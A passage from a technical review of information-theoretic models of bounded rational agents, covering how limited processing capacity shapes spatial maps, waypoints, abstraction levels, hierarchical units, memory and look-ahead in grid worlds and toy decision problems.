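where d is the walking distance between the two locations and D is the largest average error allowed. In one example, walls divide a world of 10 by 10 cells into four equal rooms. With only 0.03 bits, the agent uses the cells on either side of the doors as its approximate locations and is wrong by 5.7 steps on average. With 0.8 bits it mostly uses the centres of the rooms, and the error falls to 3.3 steps. The places that best stand for the rest of the world therefore change as capacity grows.

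Catenacci Volpi and Polani then use the information bottleneck method to group the true locations into clusters that carry as much information as possible about the approximate ones. In a world with four rooms of different sizes, they obtain one cluster per room. In a world with 16 rooms, if they use two, four or eight clusters, each cluster combines whole neighbouring rooms, and if they use 16, each room has its own. A ten-storey building has one cluster for each floor and another for the lift and the areas around its entrances.

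These results depend on the settings Catenacci Volpi and Polani chose. When they made the approximate location more precise and required the clusters to preserve less of it, one cluster covered two rooms without quite following their walls, and another room was split between two clusters. An agent with a very precise location can tell each cell from its neighbours but no longer registers the longer distances between rooms. For the 16 rooms and the ten-storey building, they chose settings that would make the clusters match the layout. So limited information can produce clusters that match rooms, but these examples don't show that it usually will.

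They also report that the method prefers clusters of equal size when it has more freedom to compress. If each location belongs to exactly one cluster, equal-sized clusters reveal the most about the location, so compression can't be the whole reason for this preference. As with van Dijk's ratio, their advantage is that they can carry more information.

Catenacci Volpi and Polani acknowledge that much of this can be seen as ordinary clustering by walking distance, expressed in terms of information. They see the real advantage in what they do next, which is to ask whether an agent can add detail to a coarse map without starting again. In theory, it can do so with no loss if the coarse description S₁* reveals nothing about the location beyond what the finer one, S₂*, already does:

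I(S;S₁*|S₂*) = 0

This rarely holds exactly in the 100-cell world, but the loss is often small. In one case, the agent starts with a map of 0.40 bits and later adds 4.24 bits of detail. Its average error is then 0.470 steps, compared with 0.451 for a map of the same total size made in one go. An agent could therefore build a layered description of space, from coarse to fine, with little extra error.

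### Waypoints that change with capacity

Archer, Catenacci Volpi and colleagues (2022), in *A space of goals*, looked at how the cost of information changes which places are worth visiting on the way to a goal. Their agent knows its goal for free but pays for using information about its position. They call the total for a whole trip its decision information:

I_D(s) = E[log₂(p(a|s)/p̂(a)) + I_D(s′)]

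Here s is the current state, s′ is the next one, and p̂(a) is the agent's habit on trips to this goal. The habit is an average over the cells the agent passes through, weighted by how often it is in each of them before it arrives. Each step adds to the total according to how far the agent's policy in that cell departs from its habit. Archer and colleagues combine this with the length of the trip to get what they call the free energy:

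F = I_D/β + expected number of steps

The information a trip requires depends heavily on where it ends. In an open 5 by 5 grid with β at 100, Archer and colleagues found that going from the centre to a corner takes 1.42 bits and returning takes 5.42 bits, although both trips are four steps long. The return trip takes more information because the walls guide the agent into the corner, while nothing guides it to the centre.

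On an ordinary map, a place lies on a shortest route if going there first adds nothing to the distance. An infodesic applies the same idea to free energy. It is a sequence of states in which the costs of the separate legs add up to the cost of the direct trip:

F(s→g) = F(s→s′) + F(s′→g)

Because exact cases can be rare, Archer and colleagues also accept sequences that come close. They searched for these in an open 7-by-7 grid, where the agent can move diagonally as well as straight.

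With β at 100, the cell diagonally next to the goal is a good waypoint for a trip along an edge from corner to corner. The agent can leave the edge and approach the goal along the diagonal, where its moves fit its habit better, and still arrive in six steps, the minimum.

With β at 0.07, the corners serve as waypoints most often, followed by cells on the edges and diagonals. One trip, from near the bottom of the grid to a cell next to the centre, takes at least three steps. Going through a corner raises the minimum to seven but reduces the free energy by about 19%. Climbers do something similar in fog when they aim well to one side of their destination until they reach a fence, then follow the fence to it. This route is longer but requires less precision.

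Lowering β also changes the shape of the whole map. Archer and colleagues drew an 11 by 11 grid using free energy as the distance between cells. It looked like an ordinary grid with β at 100, but with β at 0.1 it looked like a net wrapped around a ball, with the corners drawn together. The corners had become easy to reach from almost anywhere, although they are the cells farthest apart in the original grid.

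At the lowest capacity they examined in this way, with β at 0.01, a waypoint can help even on a trip of one step. The agent starts in a corner and has to reach the cell beside it. Its policy has to be nearly the same everywhere, and the moves that suit the rest of the grid mostly send it into the walls there. It makes the right move less than 2% of the time, and the trip has a free energy of 73.9. If it first heads for the cell diagonally next to the corner and then switches policy to reach the goal, the total free energy is 10.9.

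Most of that saving is possible because the model has no penalty for changing policies. An agent with two policies has to know which one it is following, and van Dijk's models penalise this kind of goal information. Archer and colleagues conjecture that, with a suitable penalty for switching, the direct trip would always do at least as well as one through a waypoint, although elsewhere they leave open that the waypoint could sometimes do better. The advantage of using corners also depends on bumping into a wall wasting only one step. They expect that a larger penalty would make the agent avoid walls and corners, especially when its capacity is low.

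In some models, an agent with limited capacity needs an intermediate goal. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) describes an agent whose policy may depart from its default by at most 1 bit. When the target area is centred 2 units from the starting point, the agent can find a policy within this limit that favours the target over a similar area on the other side, but at 2.5 units no policy within the limit does so. The proposed solution is an intermediate goal centred on the policy closest to the target that is still within the limit. With a higher limit, the agent could aim for the target directly.

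## When does limited capacity make an agent treat different situations alike?

An agent can also use less information by responding to different situations in the same way, even if it has only one goal. Genewein and Braun studied this in single decisions. When their agent can process only a few bits of information about its situation, its response can't vary much from one situation to the next, so it needs actions that work reasonably well in several of them. Genewein and Braun call this abstraction.

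Some abstraction doesn't reduce the agent's reward. In one example, the agent colours cells in a 3-by-3 grid and faces three tasks. In the first, each coloured cell earns 1, but one row and one column have to stay white, so the most it can earn is 4. In the second, any pattern with exactly four coloured cells earns 4. In the third, each coloured cell earns 1 if the number of coloured cells is even, so the most it can earn is 8. With β at 10, the agent handles the first two tasks identically. Of the 126 patterns with four coloured cells, it uses only the nine that also leave a row and a column white, because these earn the maximum in both tasks. In the third task it colours eight cells. With β at 0.1, it uses four-cell patterns in the third task too, and earns 4 instead of 8.

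An agent treats situations that share a best action alike if there is any penalty for processing information. It also treats situations with different best actions alike, but only if the penalty for distinguishing them is greater than the reward it loses by not doing so.

### From single items to whole departments

Genewein and colleagues applied the same model to a shop that recommends a second item to someone who has just bought one. After a laptop, the best recommendation is a laptop sleeve, which is worth 3 utils, but a sleeve is worth nothing after any other purchase. The best-selling computer product is worth 2.2 utils after a laptop, a monitor or a game pad. The best-selling electrical product is worth 1.6 utils after any of these, or after a coffee machine, a vacuum cleaner or an electric toothbrush. The food department has the same structure, with fruit and baking as its categories.

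When β is close to zero, the shop recommends the same thing to everyone. When β is 1.3, it recommends the category's best-seller after most purchases and makes specific recommendations for only three items. When β is very high, every item has its own recommendation.

The agent moves between these levels in jumps, which are easiest to see if we split the information it uses into two parts:

I(W;A) = H(A) − H(A|W)

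H(A) measures the variety of the agent's actions across all situations, and H(A|W) measures how random its choice is once the situation is known. Genewein and colleagues plotted H(A) against β and found flat stretches separated by sudden upward jumps. Each flat stretch is one level of abstraction, where the agent keeps to one set of actions and gets better at matching them to situations. At each jump, it switches to a different set of actions and its expected utility rises sharply.

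Genewein and colleagues stress that the groups come from the utility function and that nobody clustered the items by similarity, beforehand or afterwards. This is true, but the designers built the groups into that function. The shop can recommend a category's best-seller only because the designers included it as an action and gave it a utility of 2.2 throughout the category.

### When is a middle level worthwhile?

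A smaller example shows how much depends on these utilities. Suppose there are eight equally likely situations in two categories of four. Each situation has a specific action that pays 3 there and nothing elsewhere. Each category has an action that pays 2.2 in all four of its situations and nothing outside them, and one universal action pays 1.6 everywhere. An agent that always picks the right specific action needs 3 bits. Picking the right category action takes 1 bit, and the universal action takes none. This is what each policy has left after paying for its information:

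| Policy | Utility before cost | Bits | Left at 0.3 utils per bit | Left at 0.5 | Left at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | 3.0 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Category | 2.2 | 1 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Universal | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Identifying the category takes one bit and adds 0.6 utils, so the category policy beats the universal one when the penalty per bit is below 0.6 utils. Identifying the exact situation takes two more bits and adds another 0.8 utils, or 0.4 per bit, so the category policy beats the specific one when the penalty is above 0.4. The category policy is therefore best only when the penalty is between 0.4 and 0.6 utils per bit.

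Now suppose each category contains two situations instead of four, and the payoffs stay the same. Identifying the exact situation takes only one bit beyond the category, and that bit adds the full 0.8 utils. The category policy beats the specific policy only if each bit processed reduces the agent's net payoff by more than 0.8 utils, and it beats the universal policy only if the reduction is less than 0.6, so it is never the best of the three. When the reduction per bit rises past 0.7 utils, the agent switches directly from specific actions to the universal one.

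An agent with a fixed capacity of 1 bit can still take the specific actions part of the time, so it doesn't necessarily have to use the categories. With two situations per category, an agent that takes the right specific action half the time and the universal action otherwise uses 1 bit on average and earns 2.3 utils, more than the 2.2 it would get from the category actions. With four situations per category, it can take the specific action only a third of the time, and this mixture earns about 2.07 utils, less than the category actions would.

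Genewein and colleagues draw this comparison as a rate-utility curve, which shows the highest expected utility an agent can reach with each amount of information. An agent below the curve could get more utility with the same information, or the same utility with less information. The slope at any point is 1/β, the penalty per unit of information.

Unlike these fixed policies, the agent in their model can also use less information by sometimes picking the wrong action, as in the two-task example. If we solve the eight-situation example with the formula for p(a|w), the category level is best when each bit of information used reduces utility by about 0.41 to 0.72 utils. As this penalty falls through that range, the agent's rate of picking the right category action rises from 89% to 98%, while H(A) stays at exactly 1 bit. Just below 0.41, the agent switches to the eight specific actions, and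 the information it uses jumps from 0.84 to 2.65 bits. With two situations per category, the category level is still not best at any penalty.

Limited capacity therefore gives an agent a reason to use a compromise, but a middle level appears only if the utilities make some compromise good enough. In the shop, the designers included one directly. In van Dijk's grid worlds, the shared routes to doorways are the compromises.

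Genewein and Braun's model also doesn't count the computation needed to find the best habit p(a). This matters little if the agent can use the same habit for thousands of decisions. But if the situations or their frequencies keep changing, finding a good compromise could take more effort than it saves.

### Perceiving only what matters for action

So far the agent has seen each situation perfectly and economised only on its response. Genewein and colleagues also studied a serial model, in which the agent first forms a percept x of the situation and then chooses an action from the percept alone. Both steps have a price:

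maximise E[U(W,A)] − (1/β₁) I(W;X) − (1/β₂) I(X;A)

Here β₁ sets the price of perceiving and β₂ the price of acting on what one perceives. The solution for the second step is like that for a single decision, except that the agent has to average the utility over the situations its percept could stand for:

p(a|x) = p(a) exp(β₂ Σ p(w|x) U(w,a)) / Z(x)

The solution for the first step has the same form again:

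p(x|w) = p(x) exp(β₁ V(w,x)) / Z(w)

V(w,x) is the utility the agent can expect in situation w if it acts on percept x, minus a penalty for adapting its action to that percept. A percept is therefore valuable only for the action it leads to. If two situations have the same utility for every action, V is the same for both, and so are the agent's percepts of them, even if the situations look different.

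In their example, an animal meets three sizes of insect, three of rodent and three of big cat. It can eat the insects and rodents, but the cats can eat it. It can wait in ambush, sneak up or flee. An ambush works equally well on insects and rodents. Sneaking up works better than an ambush on insects but worse on rodents, which have better hearing. The animal also has some special hunting patterns, which are worth using only on insects of a particular size.

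When neither step is tightly limited (β₁ = 8, β₂ = 10), the animal perceives each size of insect separately but has just one percept for rodents and one for cats. This takes about 2 bits. Telling all nine sizes apart would take nearly 3.2 bits if they were equally common, and the extra information would be useless, because the animal does the same thing for every size of cat.

Genewein and colleagues then put a high penalty on the information used to choose an action (β₂ = 1) and left the penalty on perception unchanged. The penalty outweighed the benefit of responding differently to insects and rodents, and the animal stopped distinguishing them in perception too. Its percepts amounted to "predator" and "prey". The same two concepts appeared when they put the high penalty on perception instead (β₁ = 1, β₂ = 10).

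They compared these percepts with a hand-built sensor that reports an animal's size with some random error. When both carried the same amount of information, the optimal percepts led to higher utility, as expected, because they are fitted to the utilities, which the sensor ignores. The change after acting became harder is more informative, because the animal's senses were the same and no harder to use, but a distinction it had been making was no longer worth making because it couldn't act on it. In that case both versions achieved about 3 utils, and the optimal percepts used less information.

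These solutions are less certain than those for single decisions. Genewein and colleagues repeated the updates until the values stopped changing, but they have no proof that this leads to the best solution, and different starting points sometimes led to different results. When the penalty on processing information was small, starting with a nearly separate percept for each situation worked much better than starting at random.

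The guarantee for single decisions doesn't carry over because it relies on the point halfway between two equally good solutions being at least as good as either. Percepts are only labels, so swapping the labels for predator and prey gives an equally good solution. Halfway between these two solutions, each label is as likely for a predator as for prey, so the percept is useless. In the first predator example, the animal did reach the highest possible utility, so it could only have fallen short in how efficiently it used information.

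### Starting coarse and refining later

In all these models the agent knows the utilities in advance, but an agent that is still learning has another reason to ignore detail. *The Value of Abstraction* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a camper who needs to find a bridge every morning. The camper could find the quickest route by learning every tree and shortcut. Walking to the river and following it to the bridge takes longer, but that route is much faster to learn. A camper who stays long enough may want to start with the river route and add shortcuts later.

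Research on state abstraction as compression had mostly looked for one good level of detail. In *State Abstraction as Compression in Apprenticeship Learning*, David Abel and colleagues (2019) used the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm to group states for a learner that copies an expert, balancing compression against performance. *Learning Discrete State Abstractions With Deep Variational Inference* (2020) argues that such groups can represent only the policies they were trained on, so an agent can't use them to plan for a new task. For example, two states where the expert turns left may require different moves once the goal changes.

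In *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, Rosas (2026) proposes a rule for when to add detail. He compares states by their rewards and by where their actions lead, instead of by what an expert does, and he compresses actions as well as states. For example, a walking agent moves its right leg when the left is on the ground, and its left leg when the right is. It could treat these two commands as one abstract action, "advance the free leg".

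The rule comes from a limit on how wrong the agent's estimates of long-run reward can be:

largest value error ≤ (learning error + abstraction error) / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor. The learning error is how much the estimates would still change in another round of updates, if the agent kept its current abstraction. The abstraction error comes from letting one state stand in for another. To measure it, Rosas matches each action in one state with the most similar action in the other, compares their rewards and their consequences, and takes the worst case over all states.

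More practice with the same abstraction can reduce only the learning error. Once the two errors are equal, even perfect learning would no more than halve the limit. Rosas therefore has the agent begin with a coarse abstraction and move to a finer one when the learning error falls to the size of the abstraction error. The finer abstractions come from minimising

I(S;S̄) + λ I(S,A;Ā|S̄) + β × average distortion

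where S̄ and Ā are the abstract states and actions, λ sets the relative price of information about actions, and the distortion measures how much a state and action differ from those that represent them. As before, a higher β means more detail.

He tested the method on the taxi problem and two other standard problems. In Four Rooms the agent walks to one of four goals, and in DoorKey it has to fetch a key to get through a door. The table shows the share of each problem's states and actions that remained when the agent first reached an optimal policy. These shares are effective numbers, calculated from the bits the abstraction keeps, and the overall share is the product of the two.

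| Problem | State-action pairs | Share kept by an exact method | Share kept by Rosas's method | States | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms | 1,664 | 95.2% | 31.8% | 36.8% | 86.4% |
| Taxi | 3,006 | 33.3% | 15.9% | 66.5% | 23.9% |
| DoorKey | 1,165 | 20.1% | 13.3% | 37.3% | 35.7% |

The exact method merges only pairs that have identical rewards and equivalent consequences. Rosas's method keeps less than the exact method in all three problems, but he acknowledges that the comparison is uneven, because exact merging preserves the value of every action and an optimal policy needs only the best action in each state. The last two columns are more informative, showing that Four Rooms allows a lot of compression of states but little of actions. Taxi is the reverse, since picking up and dropping off matter in only a few places.

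In a fourth problem, the agent looked after a ring of two to seven computers, which were more likely to fail when their neighbours were down. In larger rings, the agent needed a smaller share of the information to get within 1% of the reference performance. Its abstract states carried information about local patterns of failure and the total number of failed machines.

These experiments show that an agent can behave optimally with a small part of the available detail, but they don't yet show that finding that part would save the agent effort. Rosas gave the method exact knowledge of all transitions and rewards, and used this knowledge to work out how similar the state-action pairs were before learning began. Four Rooms has about 1.4 million possible comparisons between pairs, although its regular structure allows shortcuts. He also picked the levels of β for each problem and identified the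 first optimal policy by comparing its return with the known optimum, which a real learner wouldn't have.

The guarantee is also weaker in practice than in the theorem. The experiments use a discount factor of 0.95, so the limit is 20 times the sum of the two errors. The agent also switches according to the average distortion, because the worst case takes a lot of computation to find. If the average gives equal weight to all 416 states in Four Rooms, the error in one state could be up to 416 times the average. Rosas treats the average as a practical substitute, and it led to good policies in these experiments.

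### Can goals define the situations?

In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon propose that an agent's goal defines the states it distinguishes, whereas every model so far starts with a list of situations and lets the agent merge some of them. They start from experiences, which are sequences of observations and actions. A policy gives a probability distribution over experiences, and a goal is a ranking of these distributions. Two distributions belong to the same "telic" state (from the Greek word for purpose) if the agent is indifferent between them.

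Suppose someone can walk to a park by six routes. If they only want to get to the park, all six are equally good and form a single telic state. If they also want coffee on the way, they have a reason to distinguish the routes that pass the café from those that don't, so the six routes form two telic states.

This agrees with the predator example, where the animal's concepts depend on what it can gain by using them. But capacity plays a different role here, because the walker's grouping of the routes follows from indifference and would be the same even with unlimited capacity. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* represents limited capacity separately, with a tolerance ε. The agent treats two policies as equivalent if their chances of producing the desired experience differ by no more than ε. A larger tolerance gives fewer and coarser states.

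The tolerance can make telic states overlap, although the definition requires them to be separate groups of policies. Suppose ε is 5 percentage points and three policies pass the café with probabilities of 50%, 54% and 58%. The first is equivalent to the second and the second to the third, but the first and third differ by 8 points, so they are not equivalent. Fixing the boundaries in advance, for example at every 5 points, would keep the groups separate, but the boundaries would then no longer come from the goal alone.

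Capacity also limits which states an agent can reach. *Learning telic-controllable state representations* (2024) calls a set of telic states controllable if the agent can reach all of them through a series of policy changes, each within a fixed number of bits. If one state is too far away, the agent can add an intermediate goal, as in the example with a limit of 1 bit. Amir and colleagues suggest that an agent should choose goals that suit its capacity. During the opening, a chess player who can see only a few moves ahead gets little help from the goal of checkmate, but can act on the goal of developing pieces and controlling the centre. The player would then distinguish positions by how well they serve that nearer goal.

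So limited capacity could affect what an agent treats as the same by changing its goals, as well as by making its responses cruder. The evidence for this is still thin. Amir and colleagues support the proposal with small worked examples and a review of research on the brain, and they call their predictions about neural activity speculative. They also predict that an agent with telic states would learn some tasks, such as visiting several places in order within set times, faster than one that learns from reward alone, but they don't report testing this.

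## When does limited capacity split decisions into levels and lasting routines?

An agent can also divide one decision into a rough choice and a finer one, as the person in the office building does by choosing a door first and a desk later. Each choice takes fewer bits than choosing the desk directly, but dividing a single decision never reduces the total information it requires, and often increases it. Limited capacity favours levels only under further conditions, such as a limit on how much any one part of the agent can handle. The total can fall if one choice guides several steps, because the agent then needs less information at each step.

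### What an extra level adds to the total

Let W be the state, X the rough choice and A the action. The agent takes I(W;X,A) bits from the state for both choices together, and the chain rule for information splits this total in two ways:

I(W;X) + I(W;A|X) = I(W;A) + I(W;X|A)

The left side is the information behind the rough choice plus the further information the agent needs for the action. On the right, I(W;A) is the information a single-stage agent with the same behaviour would use, and I(W;X|A) is what the rough choice reveals about the state that the action does not. Because I(W;X|A) can't be negative, an extra level never lowers the total. The total stays the same only if the action already reveals everything about the state that the rough choice does.

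In the office building, choosing the room and then the desk takes no more bits in total than reading the whole address at once, because knowing the desk means knowing the room. But suppose a messenger has a letter for one of four rooms, two on each of two floors, and only has to put it in the bag for the right floor. Choosing the bag takes 1 bit. Working out the room first takes 2, and the extra bit doesn't affect which bag the letter goes in.

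Van Dijk studied this kind of layering in a grid world where the agent selects one of two "options" before each move. These options last for only one step and have no policy of their own, unlike the usual kind in reinforcement learning. He fixed the policy for the moves in advance, using the one that needs the least information in a single stage, and searched for the best way to select the options:

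minimise I(W;X) + I(W;A|X) subject to I(W;A|X) ≤ C

Without the limit C, the options would reveal nothing about the state and the agent would be a single-stage one again. The limit forces the options to take over some of the work. Because the moves depend only on the state, the information left for the second stage is

I(W;A|X) = I(W;A) − I(X;A)

so every bit that the option reveals about the move is a bit that the second stage no longer has to find. This turns the search into an information bottleneck problem, in which the option has to predict the move while revealing as little as possible about the state.

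A single-stage agent needs 1.39 bits per step to reach the goal as quickly as possible. If two stages divide the work evenly, each needs 0.819 bits. The total rises by about 18%, to 1.638 bits, but the largest load on either stage falls by 41%. The option mostly separates east from west, and the second stage separates north from south. The total rises because the option can show, for example, that the agent is west of the goal even when its next move is north.

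The agent divided its moves into two axes without being told to, but van Dijk chose the number of options and had to impose the limit on the second stage. If only the total matters, the single-stage agent is better.

### Small units and cheap units

The parallel model of Genewein and colleagues also has two levels, but it lets the agent adjust its whole behaviour to them. An upper unit looks at the situation w and makes a choice x, which selects a habit p(a|x) for the lower unit. The lower unit looks at the situation too, and adapts the habit to it. The agent solves

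maximise E[U(W,A)] − (1/β₁) I(W;X) − (1/β₃) I(W;A|X)

and the solution has the familiar form at both levels:

p(x|w) = p(x) exp(β₁ V(w,x)) / Z(w)

p(a|w,x) = p(a|x) exp(β₃ U(w,a)) / Z(w,x)

V(w,x) is the utility the lower unit can expect in situation w if it starts from habit x, minus the penalty for adapting that habit. The upper unit therefore favours habits that already suit the situation. Each habit is an average of the lower unit's behaviour in the situations where the upper unit selects that habit.

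In the serial model of perception, the second unit receives only what the first one passes on, so every bit that affects the action has to go through both units, and each needs enough capacity for the whole decision. In the parallel model, each unit can contribute different bits. If both units also have the same penalty per bit, the two penalties add up to the same sum as in van Dijk's model, and by the identity above, a single-stage agent does at least as well.

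The example is a medical system in which a patient has one of six types of disease: two types of heart disease and two types each of lung diseases A and B. Each type has a specific treatment that works best, but more general treatments work less well and require less information. An automated system makes a first diagnosis with three possible results, and a specialist for each result can then take further measurements.

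If information is expensive and all six types are equally common, the automated system separates heart disease, lung disease A and lung disease B. Only the heart specialist takes further measurements, because the general treatment for heart disease is less effective than those for the lung diseases. If heart disease becomes more common, the automated system separates its two types and groups all lung disease together. The lung specialist then takes measurements to distinguish A from B. The diseases and treatments stay the same, so the change in frequency alone moves the boundary between the two levels.

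When processing each bit uses up less utility, the system can give every patient the right specific treatment, which takes 2.6 bits. Genewein and colleagues compare two ways of doing this. One is a single large unit that uses up a tenth of a util per bit. The other is a set of smaller units that use up only a fifteenth of a util per bit but can't process more than 1.58 bits each. One small unit can't distinguish all six types, but two can together. The upper unit uses 1.58 bits to pick one of three results, and the lower unit uses the remaining bit to pick between two types.

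Here the first diagnosis can be inferred from the treatment, so the second level adds nothing to the total information. The penalty for information falls from about 0.26 utils to 0.17 only because the small units have a lower penalty per bit. If small and large units had the same penalty per bit, the two arrangements would be equally good.

Genewein and colleagues found that the agent normally does all the work at whichever level has the lower penalty for processing information. It uses both levels only if the upper level has the lower penalty but is too small to do everything. In the medical system, the upper level is too small because its diagnosis can take only three values. When they allowed six values and kept the penalties the same, the upper unit identified the exact type of disease, each habit became a single treatment, and the lower unit used no information, so the two levels no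 longer divided the work.

The upper unit can take over completely because the model doesn't penalize fetching a habit that differs greatly from the agent's average behaviour. A more general version adds this penalty as a third term, (1/β₂) I(X;A). Genewein and colleagues suggest that such a penalty could replace the cap on the number of values.

They leave open whether the cap is a fundamental condition for hierarchy. They find it plausible that hardware which processes information efficiently takes a lot of resources to build, so an agent would have little of it. They also suggest that a hierarchy could adapt more easily to a changing environment, because its more abstract levels might need little or no change. Both ideas are reasonable, but neither is a result of the model. The model does show that a penalty on information processing is not enough to produce two working levels.

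As in the serial model, the calculations can miss the best solution. Genewein and colleagues report that when processing information takes slightly fewer resources at the lower level, the calculations can end with both levels in use, even though using only the lower one would be better. Finding two active levels in a simulation therefore doesn't prove that using both is optimal.

### Many specialised units

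Gottwald and Braun (2018), in *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints*, extended the parallel model to more steps and to many units, each with its own limit. A unit is penalised for the information it takes from its inputs, given the choices of the units that selected it. They measure specialisation by how far a unit's habit narrows its choices:

specialisation = 1 − H(habit) / log₂(number of possible choices)

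A unit that uses all its possible choices equally often scores 0, and a unit that always does the same thing scores 1.

Their example is a call centre that receives 24 equally likely kinds of call, divided into three topics with two subcategories each and four kinds of call in each subcategory. The right answer to a call is worth 1, another answer from the same subcategory 0.85, another from the same topic 0.7, and any other answer 0. Always finding the right answer takes 4.6 bits.

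Gottwald and Braun gave the call centre ten units, one with 1.6 bits of capacity and nine with 0.1 bits each. They compared several ways to connect the units, and strict hierarchies performed best. In one of these hierarchies, the strongest unit sorts calls by topic, three others sort them by subcategory, and the remaining six give the answers.

The result is less impressive than it sounds, because each call passes through three units that can use at most 1.8 bits in total. The strongest unit alone could give one standard answer per topic, which takes 1.58 bits and is worth 0.79 on average. The other nine units have only tenths of a bit with which to improve on this.

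The ranking also depends on which units have the capacity. When Gottwald and Braun reduced the first unit to 1 bit and gave the second 0.5 bits, the strict hierarchies performed worse than an arrangement in which two filters process the call independently and jointly determine who answers it. The first unit could no longer distinguish the three topics reliably, and in a strict hierarchy all the other units depended on it. In another test, the first unit had only 0.4 bits and the three below it had 2.6 each. When the connections were flexible enough, the best solution bypassed the first unit.

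These calculations assume that the utilities are known in advance. Hihn and Braun (2020), in *Specialization in Hierarchical Learning Systems*, used the same two penalties to train a selector and a group of experts from experience. One task was to swing up a double pendulum and keep it balanced. Each expert was a linear controller, whose response is a weighted sum of the measurements, and no single linear controller can do the task well. The system had five experts but learned to divide the work as if there were three, with one mostly pushing left, one pushing right and one applying no force. It eventually performed about as well as a neural network that wasn't restricted to linear control.

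During training, the information used by the selector rose to log 3, the amount needed to choose among three equally common experts, while the average used by the experts fell. This fits the earlier finding that work moves to the level where information use is penalized less, since the settings made the selector's penalty a tenth of the experts'. But the system needed several experts because each one was linear, which is a different limit from a shortage of information. In a separate classification test, Hihn and Braun found that adding experts stops helping if each can process very little information, because the experts then cover such small parts of the problem that selecting the right one becomes hard.

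### Remembering the last action

So far we have treated each decision as starting from scratch. In most tasks, though, the right action now is related to the right action a moment ago, and an agent that remembers information from earlier decisions can avoid looking it up again.

If the agent's moves depend only on its current state, the information it needs for its next move, given that it remembers the last one, is

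I(W′;A′|A) = I(W′;A′) − I(A;A′)

where W′ and A′ are the next state and action. The saving is exactly what one action reveals about the next. In van Dijk's grid world, remembering one action reduces the requirement from 1.39 to 1.14 bits per step, although the agent behaves just as before.

The agent can further reduce the information it needs by making its own actions easier to predict, for example by going east whenever it has just gone south and both directions are good. Such a policy lowers the requirement to 1.07 bits. But the agent then needs 1.46 bits whenever it has no previous action to use, which is more than the 1.39 bits needed by an agent with no memory. If it forgets every second action, the best compromise is a milder policy that needs 1.41 bits without the memory and 1.09 with it, for an average of 1.25.

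A longer memory could save far more. To measure how much, van Dijk uses directed information, which counts only what each action reveals about the states so far that earlier actions had not already revealed:

I(Wᴺ→Aᴺ) = Σ I(W₁…W_t; A_t | A₁…A_(t−1))

Over a long run, this comes to 0.064 bits per step, less than 5% of what the agent takes in without a memory. The agent's past actions already contain the rest of that information.

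The figure is so low partly because every move in this world has a predictable result. An agent that observes its position once, at the start, can work out where it is from its own moves and reach the goal without observing its position again. If moves sometimes went wrong, past actions would gradually become a less reliable guide to the agent's current position. Van Dijk also notes that a complete record of past actions may be unrealistic, and that using it could require more capacity than it saves.

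### One choice for several steps

Splitting a decision into levels makes each part smaller but tends to increase the total information processed, while memory can reduce the total. Combining them can make each part smaller and also reduce the total. Suppose a warehouse worker fetches items from four shelves, two in each of two aisles. The items come in pairs, and both items in a pair are in the same aisle, but otherwise every shelf is equally likely. Choosing the shelf for each item separately takes 2 bits per item. If the worker instead chooses the aisle once per pair, remembers it, and then chooses a shelf for each item, each of the three choices takes 1 bit, for an average of 1.5 bits per item.

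Van Dijk tested this combination in the same grid world, using four options instead of two. The agent can use an option for its current move and remember it for the next one. Applying the identities for layering and memory to the two moves gives the total as

I(W;A) + I(W′;A′) + I(W;X|A) − I(X;A′)

The first two terms are the information that two separate single-stage decisions would use. Combining them therefore saves information if the option reveals more about the next action than it adds to what the current action reveals about the state. For the worker, knowing the aisle gives 1 bit about the next shelf and adds nothing to what the current shelf reveals, which saves 1 bit per pair.

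In the grid world, the average information per step begins to fall once the option carries more than about 1 bit. Van Dijk found a range in which both this average and the load on each part are lower than for the single-stage agent. The agent still reaches the goal just as quickly, so he calls this a "free lunch".

The effect is small, and van Dijk concedes that it is arguably not significant at one of the two settings he highlights. At the other, where he minimized the largest load, the average looks slightly higher than for the single-stage agent. He attributes this to his calculation, which starts with the agent equally likely to be in any cell. After one move some cells are more likely than others, which changes the information needed for the second move. The single-stage agent also has no memory, so the test shows the combined value of adding memory and layers, not the value of adding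 layers to an agent that already has memory.

### Looking ahead to later decisions

An agent can also reduce the information it will need later by choosing where to go now. A driver might take a complicated roundabout to reach a ring road and avoid the many junctions in the city centre. A model that treats each decision separately can't represent this, because it leaves out how the driver's choice affects which decisions come next.

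van Dijk and Polani (2011), in *Look-Ahead Relevant Information*, addressed this by adding up the information an agent expects to use from its current state onwards. In the version in van Dijk's thesis, this look-ahead information is

L(w) = D(p(a|w)‖p(a)) + γ E[L(w′)]

where w′ is the next state and γ discounts later steps. It has the same structure as long-run reward, with information in place of reward. The first version used the drop in uncertainty about the action, H(A) − H(A|w), in place of the divergence. But this can be negative in some states, as if being unsure there could pay back information that the agent had used earlier, so van Dijk replaced it.

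The look-ahead information then enters the policy as a further penalty:

p(a|w) = p(a) exp(β U(w,a) − γ Σ p(w′|w,a) L(w′)) / Z(w)

If two actions are equally habitual and equally rewarding, the agent now favours the one that leads to easier decisions.

In the 2011 experiment, an agent has to cross a stretch of water without falling in. It can take a land route in the north or either of two routes over lily pads. All three are equally fast, but a jump from a lily pad goes off course half the time, so the agent has to track its position closely there. On land, several moves are usually safe. An agent that considers only the current step divides its northern crossings about evenly between land and lily pads. An agent that looks ahead takes the land route whenever it can, and performs equally well with 0.78 bits of information per step, about 25% less than the first agent.

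It does use more information than the other agent in the first five steps, while making sure it reaches the land route. The advantage also shrinks as the agent accepts worse performance, and at the lowest values of β, looking ahead requires slightly more information than ignoring the future. Van Dijk and Polani describe their method as a heuristic and say neither approach finds the best trade-off in every case.

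Looking ahead can lead an agent to change its surroundings as well as its route. In the thesis, a robot patrols a circular track with three lanes and six obstacles. It can steer round an obstacle or push it down, which doesn't reduce its reward, and a fallen obstacle stays down for ten rounds on average. A robot that only maximises reward mixes steering and pushing, and uses 1.83 bits per step. A robot that minimises information one step at a time avoids the obstacles and uses 0.45 bits. A robot that looks ahead keeps the two obstacles in a single lane pushed down and goes straight round, using 0.13 bits. A push takes more information at the time because it is an unusual action, but it makes the next hundred or so steps simpler.

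### Routines held in memory

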